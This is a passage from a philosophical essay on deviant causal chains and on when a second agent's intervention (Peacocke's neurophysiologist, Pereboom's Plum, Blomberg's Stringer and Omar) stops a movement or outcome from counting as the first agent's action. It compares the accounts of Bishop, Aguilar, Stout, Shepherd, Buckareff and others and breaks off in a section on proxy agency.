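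This repair is attractive, but it changes the analysis and leaves intermediate cases unsettled. Ruben allows that the helper may rely on what happens inside the patient. Suppose the helper has to hold the wires more tightly for larger movements, and so must find out how large a movement the patient intends. He now uses her intention to decide what to do, as the neurophysiologist does, though her own impulse still moves the arm. The more his adjustments determine the movement, the more he resembles the neurophysiologist, even if the information goes to the same people throughout.

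### Feedback that the neurophysiologist passes on

Aguilar argues that a patient can meet all of Bishop's conditions and still not act. Aguilar adds one more link to Peacocke's case. The neurophysiologist reads the patient's intention and moves her arm as before, but he also sends information about the movement back to her brain. If a causal chain can run through him from her brain to her arm, it can run through him in the other direction. Both now receive the feedback, so the fourth clause no longer excludes the case.

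Bishop might deny that a second agent can relay feedback, but Aguilar points out that this would be hard to reconcile with his verdict on the assistant. Someone who can connect a patient's brain to her arm by holding one pair of wires can surely connect her arm to her brain by holding another. The words "if to anyone's" don't exclude Aguilar's patient either, since the relayed signal does return to her. Bishop could instead require that the feedback return to the patient and to nobody else. That would exclude the relay, but it would also exclude the case of an assistant who holds the wires and happens to watch her arm as he adjusts his grip, which would give Ruben a much easier counterexample.

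A better reply is that the patient must be able to use the information. If she learns that her arm has reached 12 degrees but can do nothing about it, she is only observing the movement. But the case can meet this requirement if she responds to each report by adjusting her intention, and the neurophysiologist reads each adjustment and carries it out. The feedback then guides the movement through her mind, yet he still decides whether to make each correction. If it was wholly up to him how her arm moved when she formed one intention, it is hard to see how forming a series of them gives her direct control. This is the most damaging objection to the feedback condition, because it shows that information can pass through the patient's mind while the neurophysiologist keeps the power to decide what happens, and Bishop's own complaint about him concerned that power.

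Aguilar's other counterexample involves misleading feedback and needs no second agent. An agent tries to control her body using visual information from an arrangement of mirrors and false images. For example, she might be watching a film of another person's arm, which she takes for her own, and stop moving when the arm in the film reaches 20 degrees. By coincidence, the arm in the film is always at the same angle as hers. Her intention causes the movement, a different intention would have caused a different matching movement, and the feedback goes to her. Aguilar concludes that the agent meets Bishop's conditions although her movement matches her intention only by accident.

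This case is less persuasive than the relay. Its luck resembles that of Peacocke's brain substance, which does not prevent a person's movements from being intentional. Pears describes a gunman who unwittingly aims too far to the left, but a chance crosswind carries the bullet into his enemy's heart. Pears would say that the gunman killed his enemy intentionally but was lucky. One could say the same about the woman who watches the film. Aguilar also mentions a 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen, in which people unknowingly watched someone else's hand move exactly as their own did and strongly believed that they were guiding the hand they saw. They were wrong about that hand, but this is no reason to deny that they moved their own.

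Bishop could exclude the film by requiring the feedback to originate in the movement itself. Aguilar warns that this leads to familiar problems about knowledge and information. A faulty camera pointed at the woman's arm might send her a picture that was accurate only by chance. The picture would originate in the movement, but in the wrong way. Bishop introduced feedback to explain what "in the right way" means for action, and he would now have to explain what it means for feedback too.

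### A single unmonitored impulse

The feedback condition has even less effect on a movement that nobody monitors. Suppose the patient intends to twitch her finger. The neurophysiologist reads this intention, decides to carry it out, sends one impulse down the nerve and looks away. The finger twitches. He would have sent a different impulse if she had intended a different movement, so the sensitivity condition holds. No information about the finger guides the movement, so the feedback condition holds trivially. On Bishop's analysis the patient has performed a basic action, even though the neurophysiologist decided whether and how her finger moved, just as he did when he watched the monitor.

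Pears's physiologist already comes close to this, since he needs to observe only the nerve impulse, not the finger. Pears did not mention feedback in his reasons for denying that the patient acted.

Bishop cannot avoid the problem by requiring feedback, because people can act without it. Pears's child, for example, still sends nerve impulses as basic actions when the dials are disconnected and he cannot check the result. If feedback were required, neither these nor ordinary movements too quick to correct would count as actions.

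Another possible reply is that the neurophysiologist's own action involves feedback. He feels his finger on the button as he sends the impulse, and this information goes to his mind, not the patient's. If this feedback counts as part of the mechanism, the fourth clause excludes the case after all. But the assistant also feels the wires between his fingers and tightens his hold if they begin to slip. That information goes only to the assistant, so the reply would also imply that his patient does not act. Bishop could then no longer use the case that led him to look beyond Peacocke's clause.

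### The persisting intention

A servo-system needs a target for as long as it makes corrections, so an intention that disappeared after starting a movement could not guide sustained action. Aguilar asks whether the basic intention that starts a movement also regulates it. If it does, Bishop has to explain how one intention persists and monitors the behaviour; if not, how several intentions work together. Aguilar finds the single persisting intention more plausible, but says that *Natural Agency* does not address the question.

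The question also applies to the neurophysiologist. If a healthy person changes her mind when her arm has risen by 12 degrees, the arm stops. The neurophysiologist's patient may change her mind at the same point, but her arm will continue to 20 degrees if he is still working from his first reading of her intention. He would have to keep reading it to give her even indirect control throughout the movement.

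In *Naturalising Mental Action* (1997), Bishop returned to the problem of how personal action can belong to the natural causal order, and in particular to the difficulty that mental actions pose. According to Aguilar, this paper partly addresses the question about persisting intentions, and Bishop has acknowledged in correspondence with him that work remains. Even a complete answer would not resolve the cases of the relay and the unmonitored impulse, because the patient's intention in the relay can persist indefinitely and a single impulse needs no regulation.

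### The pledged helper

Bishop's remarks about the neurophysiologist's policy suggest that we can also distinguish helpers by what they have committed themselves to do. Buckareff takes up this idea in discussing Professor Plum, a character in Derk Pereboom's argument about free will. In Pereboom's story, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain to ensure that he decides to commit a murder. Buckareff imagines instead that they have pledged always to do whatever will enable Plum to achieve his goals, regardless of what they want. He says they would then be like a reliable prosthetic device and, citing Bishop's discussion, that they and Plum would share responsibility for the decision.

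It is not obvious how this fits with Bishop's claim that a policy of matching the patient's intentions makes no difference. The neurophysiologist can drop a policy whenever he likes, whereas the patient can complain if he breaks a pledge. But he is still able to break it, so what her body does is still up to him. If Bishop's reason for denying that she acts is that the neurophysiologist decides, that reason still applies when he has made a pledge, because the pledge only changes what he ought to decide.

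The neurophysiologist's pledge also makes no difference to whether the patient meets the feedback condition. She fails it if he alone monitors her arm, however faithfully he serves her, and she meets it if he sends one unmonitored impulse, even if he has promised her nothing. Shared responsibility is compatible with this, since a person can be partly responsible for a fire that she paid someone else to start. The comparison with a prosthetic device is a stronger claim, because a patient with a prosthetic nerve raises her own arm. If a pledged helper is really like such a device, his patient raises her own arm too. Whether she acts would then depend partly on his commitment to her, and perhaps on her agreement to the arrangement, and no account of where the feedback goes can explain why.

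## Other accounts of what makes a second agent's part deviant

Other philosophers have tried to explain deviance without Bishop's appeal to feedback. Myles Brand's explanation was the simplest because he did not try to separate harmless helpers from harmful ones.

In *Intending and Acting* (1984), Brand held that a first agent never acts through a causal chain that includes a second agent's action. He insisted that people can perform only their own actions, but in a passage that *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes, he allows that someone can be coerced, "even hypnotized, into acting", and still be the one who acts. So for Brand it matters when the other person intervenes. A hypnotist influences someone before she forms her intention, whereas the neurophysiologist takes over after she has formed it. Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, mentions Brand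 among those who wanted the cause of an action to be proximate, because any gap between the cause and the movement leaves room for a deviant chain. A second agent's action might seem to be such a gap.

Neither idea justifies excluding the assistant who holds the wires. If the patient raises her arm while he holds them, each of them performs their own action and neither performs the other's. Nerves also come between an intention and a movement, so if they do not create a gap, it is unclear why a hand gripping a wire should. Brand could accept that the patient does not raise her arm. But suppose she is already raising it when her artificial nerve snaps, and the assistant catches the ends so quickly that the arm never falters. On Brand's view, she stops acting then and starts again when someone solders the wires, even though she notices no difference and keeps trying in the same way.

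### Reliability and control

Aguilar thought Peacocke's exclusion of second agents was arbitrary. He appealed to reliability instead in a 2010 chapter, "Agential Systems, Causal Deviance, and Reliability", and returned to the topic in "Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability" (2012). Reliability is attractive because it lets a causal theorist assess a helper in the same way as a wire. If a person can connect an intention to a movement as dependably as a nerve can, the theorist might not need a special rule for people.

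However, Pears's physiologist suggests that reliability is not sufficient for a basic action, and Peacocke's lucky brain substance suggests that it is not necessary. Anyone who defends the reliability account must reject these verdicts or say more about what the link has to withstand. A natural requirement is that it work whatever anyone else wants. A nerve meets this requirement, but the physiologist does not, because he reproduces the impulse only as long as he wants to. Unfortunately, the same is true of the assistant who holds the wires. The stricter requirement therefore excludes both helpers, and the looser one admits both if they are diligent.

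Joshua Shepherd, in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), explains non-deviance in terms of the agent's control. Kim Frost sets out Shepherd's definition of control in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (2021), by Frost, Paul and Shepherd. An agent's degree of control is relative to a plan and to how closely she must match it. It is the rate at which she succeeds across a well-selected set of circumstances, in each of which the plan helps to cause what she does. If a patient plans to raise her arm by 20 degrees, and would come within 2 degrees of this in 95 out of 100 such circumstances, her degree of control at that level of closeness is 95 per cent.

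Shepherd adds two conditions for causation to be non-deviant. The agent must be able to come this close repeatedly in circumstances like the actual ones, and the causal pathways that actually operate must lead to something close to her behaviour in such circumstances.

Frost objects that an intentional action can be clumsy and hard to repeat. In the last seconds of a school basketball game against Shepherd's team, a player with his back to the basket nervously flipped the ball up, and it went in off the rim. Shepherd denies that the player sank it intentionally. Frost replies that the player threw the ball that way because he knew where the basket was, so his success was not like winning a lottery. This reply seems right and suggests that Shepherd's conditions exclude some genuine actions.

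In another of Frost's cases, which bears more directly on second agents, a jealous demi-god stifles every causal chain in the world and replaces it with his own causing. Every chain is now deviant, but causal models of what people do remain as useful as before. Frost concludes that Shepherd has moved past the problem of deviance without solving it.

The demi-god does to everyone what the neurophysiologist does to his patient. As long as the neurophysiologist faithfully carries out the patient's intentions, she succeeds almost every time, by a pathway that would lead to success again. Shepherd's conditions therefore seem to count her as acting, unless the relevant circumstances include some in which the neurophysiologist changes his mind. Whether to include those circumstances depends on how one models the situation, and Frost thinks people who build such models already rely on their sense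 of which cases are deviant. They will hold the neurophysiologist's decisions fixed if they regard him as equipment and vary them if they think he has taken over.

### Whose mechanism is at work?

According to Buckareff, Berent Enç held in *How We Act* (2003) that an agent loses her functional integrity when she is coupled to another agent's deliberation. This fits a view of agents as systems whose parts work together to turn reasons into behaviour. When a nerve is severed, such a system is already damaged, and the assistant who holds the ends together repairs it. The neurophysiologist instead takes over the job of a working part, and does it by deliberating for himself.

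But one can draw the boundary of the system differently. Aguilar treats the patient and a neurophysiologist who relays feedback to her as parts of one larger agential system. Buckareff denies that a person and her manipulators form a single agent if what they do together serves neither her goals nor goals they have all agreed on. This reply works well when the manipulators have their own plans, but less well against Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who gives the patient exactly what she intends. A defender of Enç's criterion must still explain why she loses her integrity when the neurophysiologist helps her but not when the assistant does.

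Stout thinks the problem of deviance comes from picturing causation as a chain of events. Suppose the wind blows open a window, the window hits the button of a tumble dryer, and the dryer dries the washing. The wind caused the washing to become dry but did not dry it, and adding more links to the chain would not explain why. Stout bases his explanation on Aristotle's idea that a process is the realisation of a potential. The washing became dry through the working of a drying mechanism that did not belong to the wind.

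Stout applies this to action by describing the kind of mechanism that agents have, which characteristically brings about whatever should happen, by some standard of practical rationality, to achieve a goal. If someone wants to post a letter and the way to do it is to walk to the postbox, the mechanism makes her walk there. The standard can be flawed, and may include false assumptions about where the postbox is. On Stout's account, an agent intentionally brings about a result if and only if she embodies such a mechanism and the result is part of its working.

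A case from Robert Audi shows why the last clause matters. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut short a conversation. Ann likes to think she is making people do things they would have done anyway, so she presses her buttons, and Tom looks at his watch just as he was going to, noticing nothing. Stout agrees that Tom does not look at his watch intentionally. But he points out that Tom's movement is part of the working of a goal-directed mechanism, namely Ann's, so the question is whose agency is at work.

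This helps to explain why the neurophysiologist's case meets the sensitivity condition and the climber's does not. The patient moves as she intended because the neurophysiologist is acting skilfully, whereas nobody is acting when the climber's grip slackens. But Stout admits that he has not explained what it is to embody a mechanism. Tom's body is part of Ann's mechanism, so a mechanism's running through one's body cannot be enough for one to embody it. Stout regards this as a challenge to his approach and not an objection, but what it is to embody a mechanism is the main thing one needs to know in cases involving a second agent.

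Scott Sehon draws a more radical conclusion from deviant chains, that action explanation is irreducibly teleological. On his account, explaining an action by its goal is not an indirect way of stating its causes. According to a review of his *Free Will and Action Explanation*, he argues that causal theorists' attempts to deal with deviance fail. The climber is not a problem for such a view. He did not let go intentionally, because his grip did not loosen for the sake of getting rid of the weight, and we can say this without knowing which causal chains are the right ones.

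The neurophysiologist case is harder for Sehon. When the patient's arm rises to greet a friend, the movement makes sense in light of her goal, and if she had intended to point at the door, the neurophysiologist would have made her arm do that. But the movement makes equally good sense in light of his goal of producing the movement she intends, so one still has to say whose goal it was directed at.

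The review describes two general objections that Sehon considers, and both seem to apply here. The first is that some behaviour appears to have a teleological explanation without being an action, and the second is that it is unclear what makes such explanations true. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, describes the dispute as a stalemate, since causal theorists lack a causal notion of deviance and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations. Even if Sehon is right that no reduction succeeds, actions may still have the relevant causes. Stout gives a causal account of action without offering it as a reduction.

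### Endogenous initiation and guidance

Buckareff draws on both Enç and Stout in a causal theory of intentional agency, which he intends to cover omissions and distant results as well as bodily movements. A process is an exercise of someone's intentional agency if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. **Endogenous initiation:** the process begins when the agent, in response to reasons, acquires an intention that arises within her and not by accident.
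2. **Endogenous guidance:** the agent guides the process until she has carried out the intention, by continuing to exercise her own capacity to respond to what is going on in her and around her.

Buckareff bases these conditions on a theory of causal powers. He regards an agent as an integrated system of such powers, and holds that the powers at work in a process determine what type of process it is. If someone gives a poisoned person an antidote, the process changes from a poisoning to the neutralising of a poison. Similarly, a process that would have been the patient's own action becomes something else when another agent's powers enter into it, particularly if the patient is not knowingly cooperating with that agent. The patient meets the first condition because the intention to raise her arm is her own, but she fails the second because the neurophysiologist guides the movement.

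The appeal to powers resolves little by itself, as another of Buckareff's examples shows. Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide both neutralise hydrochloric acid, but through different types of process. So even if a helper changes the type of process, the patient may still be acting. The assistant who holds the wires, for example, adds powers of his own without stopping her from acting. It matters more who guides the process, but guidance needs as much explanation as control did.

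In *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (2020), Aguilar finds the standard causal account of guidance inadequate. He thinks causal theorists must identify the intentions that actually guide an action and recognise the limits of identifying a guided action by an intention's content. For example, the neurophysiologist and the patient both intend that her arm should rise by 20 degrees, so we cannot tell from content alone which intention guides the movement.

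### Professor Plum's decision

Buckareff uses his account to answer Pereboom's argument about free will, which compares four versions of Plum's decision to murder Ms White. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to deliberate, which makes his reasoning egoistic enough to ensure that he decides to kill her. In Case 2, they programmed him when they created him. In Case 3, a rigorous upbringing made him egoistic. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between the cases affects his responsibility, so he is not responsible in Case 4 either.

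Buckareff replies that Case 1 differs from Case 4 because Plum exercises no intentional agency in it. Plum intends to decide whether to kill White, and the neuroscientists determine how he decides. A causal chain therefore runs from Plum's intention, through the neuroscientists' action, to his acquiring an intention to kill. Buckareff thinks this chain has the same structure as the one from the patient's intention, through the neurophysiologist, to the patient's arm. In Case 4 nobody intervenes, so Plum guides his own deliberation even if earlier events determined how it would end.

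The two cases are less alike than this suggests, because Peacocke's patient has decided what to do and the neurophysiologist carries out that decision. Plum has decided only to make a decision. Deciding to spare White would fulfil that intention equally well, so the neuroscientists, rather than his intention, determine the outcome.

Buckareff replies that the two agents' intentions need not match for the chain to be deviant. Suppose Maria intends to give to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist who wants her to give to any famine charity ensures that she does. Buckareff thinks this chain is still deviant. But unlike Plum, who had not yet chosen murder, Maria has at least chosen Oxfam, and if her money goes there, she gets what she intended.

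The comparison also depends on the exact timing. If the neuroscientists press the button after Plum has formed the intention to make up his mind, their action comes between that intention and his decision. If they press it just before he forms it, the chain through them does not start from any intention of his, so it is not heteromesial. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in timing determines whether Plum really makes a decision.

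Plum also does more than the patient, because he still weighs his reasons, however selfishly, after the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom stipulates that Plum's reasoning is moderately responsive to reasons, so presumably Plum would have spared White if killing her had been certain to ruin him. Buckareff denies that Plum is responding to his own reasons, which is hard to reconcile with Pereboom's stipulation. Case 1 seems closer to Magill's case, in which a neuroscientist makes someone's will respond to a desire it would otherwise have ignored.

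If Buckareff is right about the decision, he also seems committed to a surprising view of the murder. Suppose Plum then kills White without further interference. His intention to kill her did not originate with him in the way Buckareff requires, so the killing appears to fail the condition of endogenous initiation. It would follow that Plum does not kill her intentionally, even if he plans the murder carefully and shoots her himself. Brand was stricter than Buckareff about helpers, but he would presumably have said that Plum acts, just as a hypnotised person does. In Case 1, the neuroscientists shape Plum's intention, whereas in Peacocke's case someone else takes over carrying out the patient's intention. The neuroscientists' interference may well excuse Plum, but the argument about Peacocke's patient does not show that Plum fails to act.

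### Varying one agent at a time

In discussing Plum, Buckareff borrows a more promising idea from Stout, citing the 2007 paper and *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, a chapter of Stout's *Action* (2005). On this view, the process is sensitive to the neuroscientists' intention rather than Plum's because theirs takes precedence. One can turn this into a test by changing what one agent wants while keeping the other's aims the same.

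Suppose the patient intends to raise her arm by 20 degrees and the second agent is content with this. In one variation, she intends 30 degrees and his aims stay the same. In another, she still intends 20 degrees but he wants 30.

| Second agent | She intends 30°, his aims stay the same | He wants 30°, she still intends 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Wire-holder | 30° | 20°, or no movement if he lets go |
| Neurophysiologist who matches her intention | 30° | 30° |
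| Neurophysiologist who wants 20° whatever she intends | 20° | 30° |
| Pledged helper | 30° | 20° if he keeps his pledge, 30° if he breaks it |
| Helper who vetoes some intentions | 30°, or no movement if he vetoes it | 20°, or no movement if he vetoes it |

In the wire-holder case, the angle depends on the patient's intention in both columns, unless the wire-holder lets go. When the neurophysiologist wants 20 degrees regardless of what the patient intends, the angle depends on his aims in both columns, just as Plum's decision depends on the neuroscientists' aims.

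The matching neurophysiologist is harder to classify because a change in either agent changes the angle. The first column supports those who think that his patient acts, and the second supports Peacocke and Bishop. To decide between these views, suppose that the patient intends to raise her arm by 10 degrees but he has come to want 30, so it rises by 30. He prevails whenever they conflict, which suggests that the movement was up to him even when he chose to give her what she intended. This is a better reason for denying that she acts than Bishop's point about feedback, and it also applies to the unmonitored impulse and the relay.

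The test can also give intermediate results. If a helper has to grip the wires harder for larger movements, he might be able to turn an intended 20 degrees into 24 by squeezing, but not into 60. He and the patient then share control over the angle, though she has most of it.

One has to apply the test to the mechanism that actually operates. Stout adapts the story of Tom and Ann so that Ann will intervene only if Tom is not about to look at his watch. He is about to, so she does nothing. If the test varied Tom's intention and let Ann respond, he would look at his watch whatever he intended, and the test would wrongly count the movement as hers. The test should therefore vary Tom's intention while keeping Ann idle.

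The case of the pledged helper is difficult because it is unclear what counts as one of his aims. He has promised to carry out the patient's intentions even when he would prefer something else. If only his preferences count as aims, the angle follows the patient's intention in both columns. If we also vary whether he keeps his promise, his case is no different from that of the matching neurophysiologist. The second reading seems better because he can still break his promise, and it is doubtful that his patient performs a basic action.

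A helper who vetoes some intentions, like the one who controls a switch in Magill's example, can prevent the patient's movement, but her intention fixes the angle. The test therefore supports the view that she acts when he leaves the switch alone.

The final table shows whether the patient performs a basic action under each criterion. The philosophers have given only some of these verdicts, and the others are what their criteria appear to imply. The last column concerns movements that the vetoing helper allows.

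| Account | Wire-holder | Matching neurophysiologist | Pledged helper | Vetoing helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke: no route through another's intentions | Acts, on Magill's reading | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |
| Bishop: feedback | Acts | Does not act, if only he monitors the arm | Depends on who gets the feedback | Acts |
| Brand: no second agent in the chain | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act | Acts, if allowing a movement is not an action in the chain |
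| Enç: functional integrity | Acts | Does not act | Unclear | Acts |
| Stout: whose mechanism | Acts | Does not act | Unclear until one explains "embodies" | Acts |
| Aguilar: reliability | Acts, if the helper is dependable | Acts, if dependability is enough | Acts, if dependability is enough | Acts, if vetoes are rare |
| Shepherd: control | Acts | Acts, if one holds his policy fixed | Acts, if one holds his pledge fixed | Acts, but with less control the more he vetoes |
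| Sehon: goals | Acts | Unclear whose goal the movement serves | Unclear whose goal the movement serves | Acts |
| Buckareff: endogenous guidance | Acts | Does not act | Acts, with shared responsibility | Acts, if he does not guide the movement |
| Two-way test | Acts | Does not act | Does not act, if he can still choose to break his pledge | Acts |

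## When another person's choice lies between an act and its outcome

When a manager tells a clerk to cancel an order and he does, the question is whether she cancelled it or only got him to cancel it. The order was cancelled both because she told him to do it and because he chose to comply.

### The accordion effect

Feinberg introduced the accordion effect in 1965, naming it for the way the description of an action can stretch to include its consequences or shrink to leave them out. For example, we can describe someone who flips a switch as lighting the room. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner 2013) repeats Feinberg's example of Peter, who opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him.

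Davidson took up the idea in "Agency" (1971). On his view, Peter performs only one action, the movement that opens the door, and "killing Paul" is a further description of it. Davidson wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature" (quoted in Blomberg 2023, *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*). Others, including Alvin Goldman, count the killing as an additional action that the movement generates. The attribution question arises on both views, because Peter killed Paul only if his movement is related to the death in the right way, and neither view settles whether another person's choice would break that relation.

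In "What Is the Accordion Effect?" (2006), Michael Bratman pointed out that Feinberg and Davidson had described different things. Davidson's principle is that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Feinberg also requires a specific causal verb that is true of the agent, as "kill" is true of someone who causes a death. If a driver runs a stop light and causes an accident, English has no such verb, so on Feinberg's account there is no accordion effect. Bratman found it artificial to make so much depend on vocabulary. Fockner replies that Feinberg was analyzing sentences about actions to find their implicit causal claims, and a sentence that contains the word "caused" already makes its causal claim explicit. On this reading, Feinberg and Davidson apply the accordion effect in opposite directions.

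This explains the missing verbs, but not another exception that Bratman noticed. If I persuade you to move your finger, I cause your finger to move, but I do not move your finger, even though English has the verb. Reversing the direction of the accordion does not remove this exception. Such exceptions typically occur when one person acts on another, so in these cases we cannot assume that whatever an agent causes is also something she does.

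### Stringer, Omar and Mouzone

Blomberg uses characters from the television series *The Wire* in a case that shows why people think the accordion effect stops at another person's free choice. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, though Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, judging it 80 per cent likely that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar wants revenge but could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone, finds him and shoots him.

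It is natural to say that Omar killed Mouzone and that Stringer did not. One argument for this goes as follows:

1. A person kills someone only if he causes that person's death.
2. If one person prompts another to act, and the other acts freely and knows what he is doing, the first does not cause the act or its results.
3. Omar acted freely and knew what he was doing.
4. Therefore, Stringer did not kill Mouzone.

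The second premise is close to what Feinberg called the "voluntary intervention principle", a view that H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré defended in *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to the legal scholar Glanville Williams, a later actor replaces an earlier one "as the responsible actor" provided he is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing and under no pressure from the earlier actor. But this is a claim about responsibility, and the argument above needs a claim about causation.

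The first premise does not hold for every kind of action. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Gardner (2008) points out that one can understand what it is for a table to move without knowing whether anyone moved it. Moving a table can therefore consist in causing it to move. But a promise exists only because someone promises, so describing promising as causing a promise explains nothing. Gardner says the same about attacking, threatening and conspiring. The argument leaves open whether one person can do these things through another. The first premise is safe in Stringer's case, however, because one can identify a death without mentioning a killer.

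### Can one person cause another's free act?

The simplest defence of the second premise is that free actions have no causes. Carl Ginet, for example, has argued that an action can be uncaused and still up to the agent. A causal theorist of action cannot use this defence, because the theory holds that every intentional action has causes. If Omar's belief about the murder helped to cause his action, and Stringer's words caused the belief, it is hard to see why Stringer's words did not help to cause the action too. Blomberg adds that ordinary conversation would make little sense otherwise, since people who ask for directions cause others to give them. He cites several works that support the possibility of causing a free act, including Feinberg's "Causing Voluntary Actions", which criticised Hart and Honoré's principle.

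Blomberg also argues that a result can be up to one person even though another person causes it. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether Mouzone dies, but if he withholds the antidote, Stringer's poison still causes the death. This shows that Stringer can be a cause even though Omar makes the final decision, which is all the comparison has to show. The cases do differ, since the poison works by itself unless Omar stops it, whereas the truth about the murder harms nobody unless Omar acts on it.

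Another argument against treating prompting as causing is that the second agent might have acted anyway. Many writers say this about accomplices, since a murderer often does not need the help he gets. Moore and Gardner both reject the argument because a cause need not be necessary for its effect. It would not help Stringer in any case, since Omar would have left Mouzone alone if he had not learned the truth.

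Gardner and Moore disagree about what follows if Stringer caused Omar to kill Mouzone. Moore thinks causation is transitive, so he concludes that Stringer caused Mouzone's death. Gardner rejects that inference. He accepts only that if Stringer contributed causally to Omar's act, and the act contributed causally to the death, then Stringer contributed causally to the death. Causing is one kind of causal contribution, but people can also occasion a result, procure it or allow it. So Stringer might cause Omar to cause the death without causing it himself.

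Moore replies that causal contributions differ only in degree. He thinks a special kind of contribution through human beings would require human choices to be partly exempt from causal laws, and that science has no use for such a kind. Gardner says the distinction comes from acting for reasons, which experimental science does not study. We have reason to care about what others do as a result of our actions, but we are directly responsible for our own actions and their results, and only indirectly for other people's.

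Gardner's position lets us defend a version of the second premise without treating free acts as uncaused. But we cannot use his explanation to decide whether Stringer killed Mouzone, because it assumes that we already know which results belong to Stringer's action and which to Omar's, which is the question at issue. Gardner also accepts that people sometimes cause results through others, and says that the different kinds of contribution need separate analyses. His view therefore gives no general rule that the accordion stops at a free choice.

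Fred Dretske and Marius Usher offer a different defence. They accept that Stringer causes the death but say that killing requires robust causation. Drawing on David Lewis, they hold that a cause is more robust if it would still have produced its effect in a wider range of slightly different circumstances. Human intermediaries tend to make a causal chain less robust. If Omar had noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house, for example, he might have gone home.

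The fragility of the link between act and outcome does not determine whether someone has killed. Blomberg mentions an imaginary serial killer whose weapons are Rube Goldberg machines, absurdly complicated contraptions that the slightest fault would ruin. If one of them works, he has killed his victim. Conversely, a free choice can be a reliable link. Omar may be so vengeful that hardly anything would stop him once he knew the truth, but this does not make it more natural to say that Stringer killed Mouzone. If Stringer did not kill Mouzone, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what "kill" means.

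### Building a palace and laying its bricks

A king who ordered and paid for a palace can truly be said to have built it, although he never touched a brick. But nobody would say that he laid the bricks unless he had done some of that work himself. The same masons acted on the same orders, so the difference must come from the verbs. "Build" describes producing the palace, which a person can do by organising others, whereas "lay", when said of bricks, describes the manual work and is true only of whoever did it.

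Ludwig (2017) makes a similar point in *Proxy Agency* about the verb "butter". You cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it. You may still be an agent of the buttering, since you brought it about, but "butter" requires what Ludwig calls direct causation, in which no other agent's action intervenes. Pressing a key also requires direct causation. Cancelling an order, like building a palace, can be done through other people's actions, so the manager can have cancelled the order without having pressed the clerk's keys.

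"Kill" is harder to classify. Blomberg lists Davidson, Gardner, Lewis and Ludwig among those who think the verb does not apply to the first agent when an intermediary's intentional action leads to the death. But he also raises the possibility that Stalin killed Trotsky, although Ramón Mercader wielded the ice axe. He suggests that "kill" may apply to the first agent if we can describe the intermediary's action as enabling the first agent to cause the death. Mercader's action fits this description because he was carrying out Stalin's plan. Omar's does not, because he was carrying out his own plan, which happened to suit Stringer.

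The choice of verb therefore cannot settle the matter by itself. Suppose a visitor remarks to the king that the hill would be a fine place for a palace, hoping that he will build one, and he does. The visitor's remark caused the palace to exist, and a person can build something through other people's work, but the visitor did not build the palace. With a verb like "build", other people's work counts as the subject's act only if they stand in a suitable relation to him. Bratman's worry about vocabulary is fair when English merely lacks a word, but the difference between the king and his visitor would remain in any language.

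### Four ways to get an order cancelled

To see which relations are suitable, suppose the manager wants an order cancelled and only the clerk can enter the cancellation. She might lie to him about what a key does, threaten him, or use her authority to instruct him to cancel it. Or, if she had no authority over the order, she might tell him truthfully that the customer once insulted his sister, expecting him to cancel it out of spite. She intends the same cancellation each time.

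| What she does | Does he know that he is cancelling the order? | Why he presses the key | Did she cancel the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the key prints the order | No | To print it | Yes |
| Threatens him | Yes | To avoid being hurt | Doubtful, but she forced him to cancel it |
| Instructs him with authority | Yes | To carry out her instruction | Yes |
| Tells him about the insult | Yes | To get his own back | No |

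The lie is the clearest case of acting through someone else. The clerk intentionally presses the key but does not intentionally cancel anything, so the cancellation fulfils only the manager's intention. The manager would also have cancelled the order by getting a small child to press the key, since the child would not have understood what it was doing. The second premise of the argument about Stringer covers only free and informed acts, so it does not apply to either case.

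Deception has less effect when the second agent knows what he is doing and is mistaken only about his reasons for doing it. In another of Blomberg's cases, the death of the person Omar loved really was an accident, but Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone was the murderer, and Omar kills Mouzone. Omar knows that he is killing a man and which man it is, so it is still natural to call the killing his. The verdict is less clear if the deceiver also determines whom he kills. Blomberg quotes Kai Ambos and Stefanie Bock on a man who intends to shoot a particular victim. Someone who knows this falsely identifies a passer-by as the victim, and the man shoots the passer-by.

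The threatened clerk understands exactly what he is doing, and he could refuse and accept the consequences, so it seems better to say that the manager forced him to cancel the order than that she cancelled it. Other verbs apply more readily to the person making the threat. A robber who makes a cashier hand over the takings has taken the money, even if he never reached into the till. In both cases, the second agent adopts the first agent's aim only because of the threat.

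The clerk who obeys an instruction also adopts the manager's aim, but he does so as part of his job. A clerk who acts on the news about the insult does not adopt her aim, and may not even know that she has one. His relation to the manager is like Omar's to Stringer. Free choice alone does not explain the difference between the two clerks, since the obedient clerk may be just as free to refuse. The second agent's free and informed act seems to be part of what the first agent does only if the second agent is acting for her.

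### Acting through a proxy

Ludwig, who has written about proxy agency since 2014, explains how one person's act can count as another's. A company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file on its behalf, and a buyer buys a house when someone with power of attorney closes on it for them.

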